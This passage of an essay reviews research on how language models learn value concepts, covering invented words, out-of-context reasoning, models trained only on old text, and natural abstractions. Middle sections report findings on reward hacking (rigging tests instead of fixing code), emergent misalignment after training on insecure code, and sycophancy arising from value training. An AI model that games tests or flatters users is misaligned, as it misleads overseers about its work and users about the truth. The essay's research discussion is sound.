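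Flattery is the closest of the seven to a value concept, and it is a thick one. The experiment shows that Gemma could produce flattery on request, but it doesn't test whether Gemma could tell flattery from sincere praise.

Gemma could sometimes describe what it had learned. After training on wrong answers, it defined the new word as answers showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Hewitt and colleagues checked such descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the new word. A long description closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, and all of it for flattery. A larger model, Gemini, wrote these descriptions from Gemma's answers to a series of questions. In at least one case, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's description reflected Gemma's writing style rather than the content of its answers about the word.

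Gemma's one-word synonyms were stranger. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, it gave "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked an unmodified Gemma for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from about 43 sentences to 16. The same request shortened the replies of another Google model. For flattery, Gemma gave "unrivaled", and asking for an "unrivaled" answer made its replies somewhat more flattering. A model can therefore connect a concept to words that no person would, even when the concept appears to work as intended.

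Hewitt and colleagues also taught Gemma a new word for a concept that has no everyday name, a reply to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a given alternative. With the new word, 67 per cent of Gemma's replies met this standard, compared with 28 per cent when they put five examples in the prompt. Short replies were often more probable, which may have made the concept easier for Gemma to learn. But Gemma did not simply shorten every reply, since only 4 per cent were short when Hewitt and colleagues asked for replies that were both probable and full of numbers.

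### Documents that describe values

A developer who wants an assistant to be honest can train it on examples of honest replies, or on documents that explain what honesty is and why it matters. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) mentions two attempts at the second approach, both from 2026. In one, researchers trained models on descriptions of the desired principles before the usual training on behaviour, hoping that training would then generalise better. In the other, the documents described a model that followed a set of rules, so that training on one rule might carry over to the rest.

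Descriptions can affect what a model does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to reward hack. To reward hack is to get a high score by cheating, for example by rigging a program's tests instead of fixing the program. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no demonstrations of it, and training on them could make reward hacking either more or less common. Hu and colleagues present these results as preliminary. The results are also evidence about how models act, and the training could have changed a model's view of whether Claude cheats without changing its concept of cheating.

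Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could connect a description with examples it had never seen. They used three fictitious chatbots, two from earlier research and one new. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. For each chatbot, they trained GPT-4o and a smaller model on 300 questions and answers about how it behaves, and checked that none of these contained an example of the behaviour.

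They then put up to ten replies in the style of one chatbot in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o could often identify itself as Pangolin after seeing replies in German, but both models mostly failed with the other two chatbots. After seeing words that began with vowels, GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl than before seeing any examples. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, though they could base the description partly on the replies in the prompt.

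This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach values by definition alone, because "uses words that begin with vowels" is a much clearer rule than any definition of cruelty and takes no judgement to apply. A comparable student could recite Ryder's definition of speciesism but not think of it when he visits a laboratory.

The descriptions were more useful when combined with demonstrations. Imran and colleagues took two GPT-4o models, only one of which had learned about the chatbots, and trained both on replies that never mentioned Axolotl but used a gradually increasing proportion of words beginning with vowels. The model that had learned about the chatbots picked up the behaviour more strongly.

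Unlike definitions, demonstrations show a model what to do in particular cases, but they usually fit several concepts at once. For example, most kind replies are also agreeable. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* cites a 2026 finding that training on a variety of good values made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. A document that explains the difference between kindness and agreeing with people might prevent that mistake. To test this, researchers would have to give one model the document, another the demonstrations and a third both, then test all three on cases where kindness requires disagreement.

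### Paris from distances alone

A model can also learn something that isn't stated in its training data by drawing a conclusion from facts spread across that data. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning when none of those facts are in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) designed five tests of it in *Connecting the Dots*, and the one with cities is the easiest to follow.

The researchers gave Paris a name the model could not have seen before, "City 50337". Then they wrote thousands of short exchanges about how far City 50337 was from other cities and in which direction. In one, it was 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. They left out any city within 2,000 kilometres of Paris, because a model told that City 50337 was very close to Versailles would hardly have to infer anything. They also changed the distances slightly so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

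The distance from Sydney only places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. The model has to do something equivalent while it learns to predict distances, without being told that there is a hidden city to find.

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 of these exchanges for each of five hidden cities. They then asked it which city each name stood for, without giving it any distances or letting it reason in writing. On average, it named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It also gave the correct local food a 57 per cent probability when the other options came from neighbouring countries. To check that it wasn't just saying "Paris" a lot, they compared its answers with its answers for the other hidden cities.

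When they put up to 200 of the distances in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not had this training, it essentially failed. This suggests that the fine-tuned model worked out the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and calculating when someone asked. (A recent model with permission to reason step by step would presumably do much better from the prompt.)

A model could learn a value concept in a similar way. Suppose its training text includes thousands of decisions by a hospital's ethics board. Each describes an operation and records whether the board objected, but gives no reason. If the model infers that the board objects to operations without informed consent, it has used the verdicts as GPT-3.5 used the distances. The training text contains instances (the operations) and labels (the verdicts), but it doesn't name or define the value.

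Real verdicts would be messier than distances, because ethics boards are inconsistent. Another of the five tests gives some idea of how well models learn from inconsistent evidence. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on individual flips of coins that landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. It takes at least 122 flips to tell these coins apart with reasonable confidence. The models were not good at stating the exact bias, but they gave a higher probability to 80 per cent when their coin had that bias. From those probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues could identify the right coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

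The models had much more trouble learning something that had no name. In one test, the training data followed two arithmetic rules, such as "subtract one" and "multiply by three", with no label to show which rule was in use, or that there were rules at all. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the numbers almost perfectly. But when Treutlein and colleagues gave it a list of possible rules and asked which ones it had been following, it did poorly, though better than chance. Similarly, a model might predict an ethics board's decisions very well without being able to say what the board cares about. It could still pass all three tests of representation, since none requires the model to explain itself.

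### What a model learns from bad code

Fine-tuning can also accidentally give a model indirect evidence about values. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure computer code became badly misaligned in general, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. A programmer who keeps writing insecure code is either careless or malicious, and the models seem to have generalised towards malice.

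Their behaviour alone does not show that they represented malice. Hewitt and colleagues describe a related experiment that connects a model's behaviour more directly to a concept. Researchers trained models to make risky bets, and the models became more likely to describe that behaviour as "risky". They had learned from examples of bets, not from descriptions of themselves, so they must have somehow connected the behaviour with the word.

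*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) offers an explanation of how misalignment spreads. Models that learned to cheat while training for rewards also became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers changed one line of the instructions to say that the cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the resulting misalignment was 75 to 90 per cent lower.

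The researchers suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so training a model to cheat makes it behave badly in other ways too. When the model has permission, the same action no longer counts as cheating in the relevant sense, and the association has less effect. If this is right, the models' concept of cheating depends on permission roughly as the concept of assault depends on consent. This is still a hypothesis about what the models learned in pretraining, but it explains why one line about permission made such a large difference.

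### Selecting a concept or creating one

That hypothesis supports a more general objection that fine-tuning may only select a concept the model already has, rather than teach it a new one. GPT-3.5 had learned about Paris before it was asked about City 50337. All five hidden places were famous cities, so its task was to choose one of the places it had already learned about. Similarly, a model that becomes malicious after training on bad code had already been trained on many stories about malicious people.

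Neologism learning looks like an especially clear case of selection, because the rest of the model is frozen. Gemma was already able to respond as it does to the list of numbers that represents the new word. This fits Fodor's view, but in the same sense, a model is already capable of everything it could ever say in response to a prompt. It is more useful to ask whether Gemma grouped the relevant cases together before it learned the word. It probably did for flattery, but this is less obvious for replies to which Gemini would assign a higher probability.

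Treutlein and colleagues considered a version of the same objection for arithmetic. Their models could work out simple rules such as "add 14" from examples, but pretraining text must contain many examples of such rules. They therefore tried larger numbers, and the models also did well with rules such as "add 883". Pretraining text probably contains very few discussions of adding 883, but it contains a great deal of addition and the number 883 itself, so the models may only have had to combine the two.

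A model could choose a ready-made concept, create one from nothing, or combine existing concepts in many ways. An experiment on values could distinguish these possibilities by using an invented wrong that overlaps with a familiar one. Suppose an imaginary community disapproves of "dolving", which means giving advice to anyone whose job or home depends on you, even if the advice is good and welcome. The closest familiar concept is perhaps bossiness.

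| Case | Is it bossy? | Is it dolving? |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord keeps telling his tenant how to cook | Yes | Yes |
| A manager gently gives an employee some good advice about her mortgage | No | Yes |
| A stranger on a train tells a father how to raise his children | Yes | No |
| A woman recommends a film to her neighbour | No | No |

The second and third rows matter most because a model that selected bossiness as the meaning of the new word would get both wrong while doing well on the other two. A researcher who tested it only on interfering landlords and helpful neighbours would not notice the mistake.

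One group of models would learn from a definition of dolving, and another from a large number of verdicts without explanation. A control group would learn from the same cases with the verdicts shuffled. The researcher would leave the most informative cases out of the training data and use them for the test. A model with public pretraining text, such as OLMo, would be best because the researcher could search the text for anything that resembled dolving under another name.

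If the models passed, the researcher would still have to find out whether they had the concept before fine-tuning. She could use a few labelled cases to train a simple probe to detect dolving in the activations of the model before it was fine-tuned. If the probe worked on the manager and the stranger, the information was already there for fine-tuning to select. If it worked only after fine-tuning, the training had at least made the distinction much easier to find. The probe would have to be small, since a large one might combine "advice" and "depends on you" by itself.

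She could also train two copies of the model on the new word, changing only the word's entry in the first, as Hewitt and colleagues did, and all of the weights in the second. If the first copy learned dolving as well as the second, the rest of the network already had everything the concept needed. If the first copy did worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network might lack the concept, or changing a single list of numbers might be too small an adjustment to bring it out.

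A method used by Yao and colleagues could help explain why a model succeeds. For each invented name, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that could preserve at least 70 per cent of the model's performance on the facts about that concept. The circuits became more densely connected early in training, and then their density levelled off. This might mean that a new concept was forming, or only that the name "morvil" was being linked to the model's existing representation of dogs. Comparing the circuit for "morvil" with the circuit for "dog" would help distinguish these explanations. For dolving, a researcher could delete the model's directions for advice and for dependence and see whether its concept of dolving disappeared too. If it did, the model had probably built the new concept from those parts.

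Even this experiment could not show that a model had created a missing part of a concept, because ordinary pretraining text is full of people who depend on one another. Showing that would require a model whose pretraining text lacked the part. A model trained only on old books, for example, would not have seen some later ideas.

Requiring a model to create a value concept from nothing may also be too strict. Ryder already knew about prejudice and animals when he came up with speciesism. If a model learned dolving from a definition and judged the cases of the manager and the stranger correctly, it would have done about as much as most people do when they learn a new value concept from someone else. The result would be less impressive if the model succeeded only because it had already read about a similar custom.

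## What happens when a concept is missing from the whole training text?

Ordinary pretraining text covers so much that a researcher can rarely be sure a value concept is new to a model. To be surer, she could remove mentions of the concept from the training data or train a model only on text written before anyone had named it. Researchers have tried both, though mostly to study things like pizza and computer programming rather than values.

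### Two halves that both know pizza

In October 2026, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues withheld everyday concepts from models that describe pictures (*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*). Engineers usually build such a model by connecting a trained vision model to a trained language model with an adapter, a small network that translates the vision model's activations into a form the language model can process. They then train the combination on captioned pictures.

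Gideoni and colleagues removed pizza, umbrellas, toothbrushes and a few other things from the captioned pictures. They chose things that the vision model could already tell apart from other objects and whose names had appeared in the language model's training text. After the removal, no captioned picture connected these objects to their names.

The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, named the withheld things in 21.5 per cent of test pictures, compared with 87.3 per cent when it was trained on all the captioned pictures. A much smaller model that wrote captions fell from 84.0 to 1.2 per cent, and one that matched pictures to text fell from 81.0 to 3.8 per cent.

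Some of the largest model's mistakes were worse than others. It called an umbrella a colourful kite, but it described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. Both answers were marked wrong because an answer had to contain the object's name to count as correct. The model had apparently carried a lot of information about the pizza across the adapter, even though it didn't produce the word. Similarly, a model might describe a case of speciesism quite well as "a man who thinks an ape's pain matters less" and still fail a test that accepted only the label "speciesism".

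Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure by how the two halves arrange their concepts. Suppose the adapter is a linear map T, and the vision model's activation for a zebra is the sum of its activations for a horse and for stripes. Then

T(zebra) = T(horse) + T(stripes).

An adapter that had learned horses and stripes from captions would translate zebras correctly if the vision model and the language model both represent a zebra as a horse plus stripes. Gideoni and colleagues proved that an exact linear adapter exists only if every relation of this kind in the vision model also holds in the language model. They tested about 15,000 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with less than 45 per cent for vision models.

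This makes the explanation plausible, and models whose two halves matched better also made fewer mistakes of several other well-known kinds. But Gideoni and colleagues did not test whether improving the match would let the model recognise pizza.

The experiment is modelled on Molyneux's problem, the old puzzle of whether someone born blind who gains sight could recognise by eye the shapes she knows by touch. Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2011 study of newly sighted people, who could do it after a few days. If models are similar, a little experience connecting the two halves might help them a lot.

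The models lacked a connection between two representations, each of which they had learned from many examples. In this way they resemble the networks that represent the parts of a combination but not the whole.

### Removing a subject from pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the pretraining text and trained language models from scratch on the rest. They wanted the models to be less useful to someone building a biological weapon. The models did poorly on questions about the missing subject, but they could still use information about it that was in their prompt.

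The filtered models could still read and still knew ordinary biology, which is most of what they needed to follow a passage about dangerous biology. A model that had never encountered the idea of speciesism might similarly follow Ryder's definition if the prompt included it. The filtering result is weaker evidence about whether a model would arrive at a missing idea by itself, because the prompt supplied the idea.

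Dangerous biology is also unusually easy to filter out because it has a technical vocabulary. Unfairness is harder because it appears in novels, sports reports and personal letters, often without being named. A filter that removed every example would also remove much of the language. For concepts that arose late, researchers can avoid some of this problem by using only text written before then.

### A model from 1930

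Several groups have trained historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such model its makers knew of when they released it. The model has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its makers chose that date because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

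To check whether talkie's knowledge really stops there, Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising it found them. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(p) / n,

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the text and *n* is the text's length in bytes, which is roughly its number of characters. If a model gives a sentence of 100 bytes a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, its surprise is 1 bit per byte. If the probability is 1 in 2¹⁵⁰, its surprise is 1.5. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

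Surprise at later events is a poor guide to which concepts are missing. The first sentence of a report about a moon landing is full of unfamiliar names, but nothing in a sentence such as "The apes had been wronged" would surprise a reader in 1930, even if the argument behind it were new.

Levine and colleagues also trained a model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation as talkie. Talkie did worse than this model on standard tests. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

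Their most interesting experiment tested whether models could write Python, a programming language that first appeared about sixty years after talkie's text ends. They put a few Python programs in the prompt as examples, then gave each model 100 attempts at each new problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer they gave was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

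In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. It may, but a model given 100 attempts could also make that one-character change by luck. Either way, people in 1930 knew about ciphers and how to undo a sum, so talkie lacked the notation, which the prompt supplied, but not the idea.

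### Hypertrophied lungs

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 per cent of the text came from books in Harvard's libraries. The collection has 54 billion tokens, about a fifth as many as talkie's.

TimeCapsule is smaller still, with 1.2 billion parameters, and was trained on text published between 1800 and 1875. In *TIMECAPSULE* (2026), Grigorian and Yaghoobian claim that it interprets concepts missing from its training text by analogy with concepts that are in it. Given the word "computer", it described a right lung that was enlarged, "hypertrophied" and infiltrated with pus. They suggest that the model went from calculation to statistics, then to the medical records of life insurers. For "internet", it wrote about the sea, which it called "its great enemy",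 and for "airplane", it seemed to describe a useless piece of pneumatic equipment.

If the claim were true, it would matter for values, because a model that rebuilt unfamiliar things from familiar ones might do the same with an unfamiliar kind of wrongdoing. But the evidence is three short completions and Grigorian and Yaghoobian's interpretation of them. The collection includes about 10,000 medical documents, so a small model could easily produce medical text unrelated to the prompt. A better test would prompt the model with both modern words and nonsense words, then have people look for sensible analogies in the completions without knowing which kind of word was used.

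Grigorian and Yaghoobian also examined how the model represents some evaluative words. On a map of 50 terms, "progress" was close to "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary", whereas in the modern model BERT it was close to "improvement" and "machine". They also report that "value" was closer to commerce and further from virtue than in BERT.

A model trained on Victorian books would plausibly associate progress with empire. But the map reduces many dimensions to two, which can create or exaggerate clusters, and distances in two different models have no common scale. Also, more than a third of the documents in the collection are parliamentary or legal, so "value" must often just mean price.

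### Old text on top of a modern model

An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (Qiu et al., 2024), focused more directly on morality. Qiu and colleagues collected text from nine centuries and trained models for different centuries, so that researchers could study how moral views change and whether an AI system could keep up with the changes. But they started with modern Llama models and trained them further on old text, rather than training new models from scratch.

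The models had therefore learned modern moral concepts before they were trained on the older material. Further training can change how such a model writes and which views it expresses, but there is no reason to think it erases everything the model learned before. Liu (2026) says in *Lüshi-1840* that another modern model fine-tuned on old text has no cutoff in the relevant sense. Prompting a modern model to answer as if it were 1850 is even less reliable. These models may be useful for studying changes in moral opinion, but they can't show what a model does without a later concept.

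### Talkie on spanking

In September 2026, researchers led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin used talkie to study people's beliefs about moral decline (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*). They recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain. About half talked to talkie and the rest to GPT-5.5. Participants also predicted how their model would complete sentences such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is".

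Before the conversation, both groups thought people a hundred years ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. On a seven-point scale, those who then talked to talkie lowered their rating of people a hundred years ago from 5.49 to 4.66, while those who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group.

This result is about the participants, and the evidence about talkie is in the materials that Yakura and colleagues prepared for them. The researchers collected the two models' judgments of twelve practices, including the death penalty, contraception, and marriage between people of different races. The judgments were opposite on ten of the practices. Talkie's output described spanking as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse".

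Ten out of twelve may overstate the moral gap, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects, some of them from survey questions on which public opinion had shifted most. GPT-5.5 often refused to take a side, so they made it choose one. They sampled talkie's answer to each question 25 times, and on spanking and euthanasia it often gave answers on both sides. Its most common answers matched the majority view in old opinion polls on five of eight questions. The polls dated from 1936 onwards, because there were none from talkie's own period.

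A different verdict also doesn't imply a different concept. A father in 1930 and a father today may both know what cruelty is and disagree about whether spanking is cruel. And talkie wouldn't need any concept from after 1930 to answer these questions. Its verdicts are mainly evidence about which views it expresses.

The free conversations are more suggestive. Participants often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups differently. We would expect this from a model that learned the concept of equality from people who applied it narrowly. However, Yakura and colleagues read these transcripts informally and did not set out to test talkie's concepts.

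Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a model trained only on historical text can represent a moral concept that was first named after that text was written. Such a test would have to account for several ways a collection of old texts can produce misleading results.

### Later material in old books

The most obvious problem is leakage, where later text gets into a training set meant to exclude it. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, and a smaller version could discuss Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Later text can get in because old books are given new introductions and footnotes, and because library catalogues contain wrong dates. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM, which was meant to learn nothing from after 1913, had learned something about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to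 journals that the catalogue dated by their first issue, so if a journal began before 1913, its later volumes were included too.

The Chinese model Lüshi-1840 had worse problems, because many old Chinese texts online have no dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. Liu then rebuilt the collection much more carefully and checked it for late material, using signs that the cleaning had not relied on. Liu still found prefaces from 1914 and 1921 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

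None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this remaining material. He also trained two smaller models that differed only in whether their training text included an extra 2.7 per cent, mostly court records and books from after 1820. The extra text made the model assign higher probability to events from the decades that text covered and made almost no difference elsewhere. A test of this kind based on court history could therefore easily fail to detect a few pamphlets about animals in the training text.

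Questioning models about events is not a much better test. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about events before and after 1913. By their stricter standard, the better of its two fine-tuned versions showed knowledge of only 6.2 per cent of the earlier events and 0.1 per cent of the later ones. The low score on later events is only limited evidence that later text was kept out of training, because the model also failed to recall most of the earlier events. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values would be especially hard to detect. For example, an editor's remark in 1975 that a Georgian author was "blind to the suffering of beasts" contains no date, name or event to search for.

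### Modern judges and bad scans

Fine-tuning can also bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this by teaching talkie to converse from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. But they then used one version of Claude to score its replies and trained it on conversations with another. They acknowledge that this shaped talkie's behaviour, and the smaller version wrote in listicles afterwards. If Claude gave higher scores to modern-sounding prose, it may also have given higher scores to replies that expressed modern moral views.

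Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word of a reply in their fine-tuning examples to come from the old passage it was based on, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". Modern models still wrote some of the questions and selected which examples to keep. It is unclear how much fine-tuning talkie had before it gave its moral verdicts, because Yakura and colleagues describe the version they used as instruction-tuned in one place and not instruction-tuned in another.

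Leakage and modern judges can make a historical model look better than it is, while transcription errors make it look worse. All of talkie's text came from paper and was transcribed by software that made many mistakes. In one transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City becomes the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which is worse here.

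A historical model can therefore fail a test of a moral concept because it is a weaker model or because the questions are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent.

The last difficulty is that ideas are often older than their names, which would be a problem even if the training text were perfectly dated and transcribed. Talkie's training text presumably includes Bentham and the campaigners against vivisection, who wrote before the word "speciesism" existed. If talkie recognised speciesism, that would only show that it could recognise the concept without having seen its name. Kim and colleagues' results with Korean slang already suggest that models can sometimes do this with the help of an example.

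### A test using speciesism

A direct test could keep the cutoff at the end of 1930. Ryder's leaflet appeared forty years later, so a misdated book from the 1940s would do little harm. The researcher would still search the whole collection for the word "speciesism", for Ryder and Singer, and for other signs of later writing about animals that the original filter did not check for.

The researcher could train four versions of the same model, using Liu's method of changing a small part of an otherwise identical collection of texts. This is better than comparing talkie with its web-trained twin, which would not be enough because their training texts differ in subject, style and transcription quality as well as date.

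| Training text | What the version is for |
|---|---|
| Everything up to 1930 | To see whether the model can do without the name |
| The same, without passages that liken the treatment of animals to slavery or other unfair discrimination | To see whether it can combine the two ideas by itself |
| The same as the first, without an equal amount of other writing about animals | To see whether losing text about animals does damage in itself |
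| Everything up to 1930, plus modern writing about speciesism | To see whether a model of this size can learn the concept at all |

The researcher should print, scan and transcribe the modern writing like the rest, so that the model can't recognise it by its clean spelling. To find the passages to remove, she could use a modern language model, as Liu did to date his books, as long as it only labels text. She could measure how many passages the labelling model misses by first hiding a few hundred known ones in the collection.

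The test cases must distinguish speciesism from ordinary cruelty to animals, which people in 1930 already understood. Cases based on Ryder's definition might look like this.

| Case | Is it cruel? | Is it speciesist? |
|---|---|---|
| A carter starves a mule because it is only a mule | Yes | Yes |
| A groom in a temper beats a horse, just as he beats the stable boy | Yes | No |
| A doctor painlessly kills a healthy ape for research, but would spare a human being who understood no more than the ape, purely because of species | Probably not | Yes |
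| A farmer sends his son to school but not his dog, because the dog cannot learn to read | No | No |

A model that has only the concept of cruelty to animals will mislabel the cases of the groom and the doctor. Several people who know Ryder's definition should label the cases independently, and the researcher should drop any case they disagree on. The case descriptions should be written in 1920s prose.

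The researcher would use pretrained models without fine-tuning them for conversation. Such models can't reliably follow instructions, but they can complete sentences, and Yakura and colleagues got verdicts from talkie in much this way. She could define speciesism in the prompt under an invented name, describe a case, and compare the probabilities the model gives to "this was an instance of it" and "this was no instance of it". The invented name would reduce the advantage of a model whose training text included the word "speciesism" in a leaked document.

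That part of the test supplies a definition, so it only shows whether the model can apply one. To find out whether the model already groups the cases together, the researcher could train a small probe on examples that involve people and never mention animals. The probe would learn to tell prejudice, such as a landlady turning away a lodger because he is Irish, from other reasons, such as turning him away because he is rude. The researcher would then test the probe on the carter, the groom, the doctor and the farmer.

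If the probe responded to the carter and the doctor but not to the groom or the farmer, the model would be representing mistreatment based on species as something like prejudice, even though the researcher had not trained the probe to detect that. She would have to check that the probe was not just responding to the wording. For example, it should not respond to a man who burns a chair "because it is only a chair", since that is not prejudice. She could then delete the probe's direction and see whether this changes the model's answers about the doctor more than deleting random directions does.

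Every version should also be tested in the same way on an old concept with its name hidden, such as snobbery. The old concept should appear in the text about as often as the treatment of animals does, since the number of examples seems to affect how a model represents something. If a model cannot recognise snobbery, it is too weak for us to conclude anything from its failure on speciesism.

Suppose the models pass the test on snobbery. If the first and third versions recognise speciesism and the second does not, the first and third were relying on writers like Bentham who had already made the comparison. If the second version also succeeds, it has probably combined the concepts of unfair discrimination and species by itself, though the filter may have missed some passages. The researcher could check for missed passages by filtering more strictly and seeing whether the score falls. If only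 the fourth version succeeds, a model of this size needs later examples.

Model size is the main practical obstacle. Liu trained each of his smaller models in about four hours on a single processor, but a model that small would probably fail on snobbery. Talkie is much more capable but still manages only the simplest Python. Training four models of its size would be expensive. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a larger model and estimated they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text.

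This design could not show what happens when a necessary part of the concept is missing, even with a much larger model, because all four versions would be trained on plenty of text about unfair discrimination among people. Researchers would also have to remove that text, which appears in a large share of the novels, sermons, court reports and newspapers that make up the collection.

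## Would any capable learner arrive at human value concepts?

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argues that many human concepts follow from how the world is structured, so very different learners would arrive at them. If this is true of value concepts, a model whose training text never mentioned unfair discrimination might still form the concept from what else it learned about the world.

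### What matters from far away

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth claims that for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system takes far fewer numbers to describe than the system itself. He thinks these short summaries, which he calls natural abstractions, are the concepts people normally use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

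A woman across a field from an oak can predict its shade and acorns mostly from a few facts, such as its species, height and health, without knowing where its molecules are. "Far away" can also mean later in time, or in another wood, where what she learned from this oak will help her predict the next one. Wentworth adds in the comments that if a single tree survived the destruction of the Earth, much of its DNA would no longer help predict anything elsewhere, and would stop being a natural abstraction.

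In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes a theorem about worlds like ours, in which things directly affect only their neighbours. In such a world, information still matters far away only if it passes almost perfectly through each step, just as a message in the children's game of telephone eventually disappears if it loses a little each time. At the time of the interview, his theorems did not cover which minds would learn the information that survives.

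*Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives conditions under which one learner's concept must translate into another's. The concept has to capture all the information that different parts of the data carry about one another, and a learner has to be able to infer the concept from any one part.

Suppose the elders of a fishing village settle disputes over the catch. They have a rule, which is either to divide it equally or to divide it by need, and they follow their rule 90 per cent of the time. An outsider looks only at disputes in which the two rules give different answers. If she thinks the rules are equally likely, she expects an equal division half the time. After seeing one equal division, she should raise her estimate for the next dispute to

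0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

But if someone tells her that the rule is equal division, her estimate is 0.9 whatever happened in earlier disputes, because those disputes were useful only as evidence about the rule. She could also work out the rule from almost any ten disputes. If nine of them end in equal division, the odds in favour of that rule are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

The village's rule therefore nearly meets both conditions. A second outsider who predicted the disputes equally well, but thought about them differently, should have something in his model that translates into the same rule. But the next village may divide its catch by need, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a single concept of fairness behind both rules. Someone predicting disputes in both villages would probably still need a concept like "what people here consider a proper share".

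### Is "fair" like "tree"?

A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that a natural concept must depend mostly on the thing it describes, not on the history of the people using it. "Tree" more plausibly meets this condition than "justice" does. The commenter allowed that game theory might supply part of the concept of justice, but expected the human version to depend heavily on innate social instincts, which came from a long and rather chaotic evolution.

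The part that comes from game theory could be something like reciprocity. Any two creatures that repeatedly hunt together each have a reason to track whether the other takes more than it contributes. The human concept of fairness is much broader, since it also applies to exam marks, inheritances and prison sentences.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes concepts that people invent for a particular purpose, such as "pawn" in chess. Without the game, nobody would group certain pieces of wood as pawns, so other minds are under no clear pressure to form the concept. "Informed consent" seems closer to "pawn" than to "tree", because it depends on institutions such as hospitals and courts. But anyone who wants to predict a chess player's next move needs the concept of a pawn, even if they have no interest in playing.

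Wentworth's rough test of whether a concept is natural is whether people can usually pick it up from a few examples without a formal definition. In the AXRP interview, he gives the example of a baby who learns the word "apple" from one or two apples. There are so many possible ways to sort images into apples and everything else that the baby could never find the right one by elimination. He concludes that she must already have some idea of which groups of things are likely to have a name. (Fodor would have enjoyed this argument.)

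"Fair" passes the test quite well, since small children often complain about unfairness. But those children share the social instincts of the adults teaching them the word, so their success shows only that humans learn the concept easily, not that any capable learner would.

Wentworth says in the interview that human concepts sometimes miss the natural boundaries. One sign of this, he says, is a word that constantly confuses people because they mean different things by it. It is hard to tell whether "fair" is such a word. Two brothers arguing about their father's will may both appeal to fairness, one because he nursed their father and the other because he is poorer. They disagree about the right division, but each probably understands the other's argument.

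### Alignment by default

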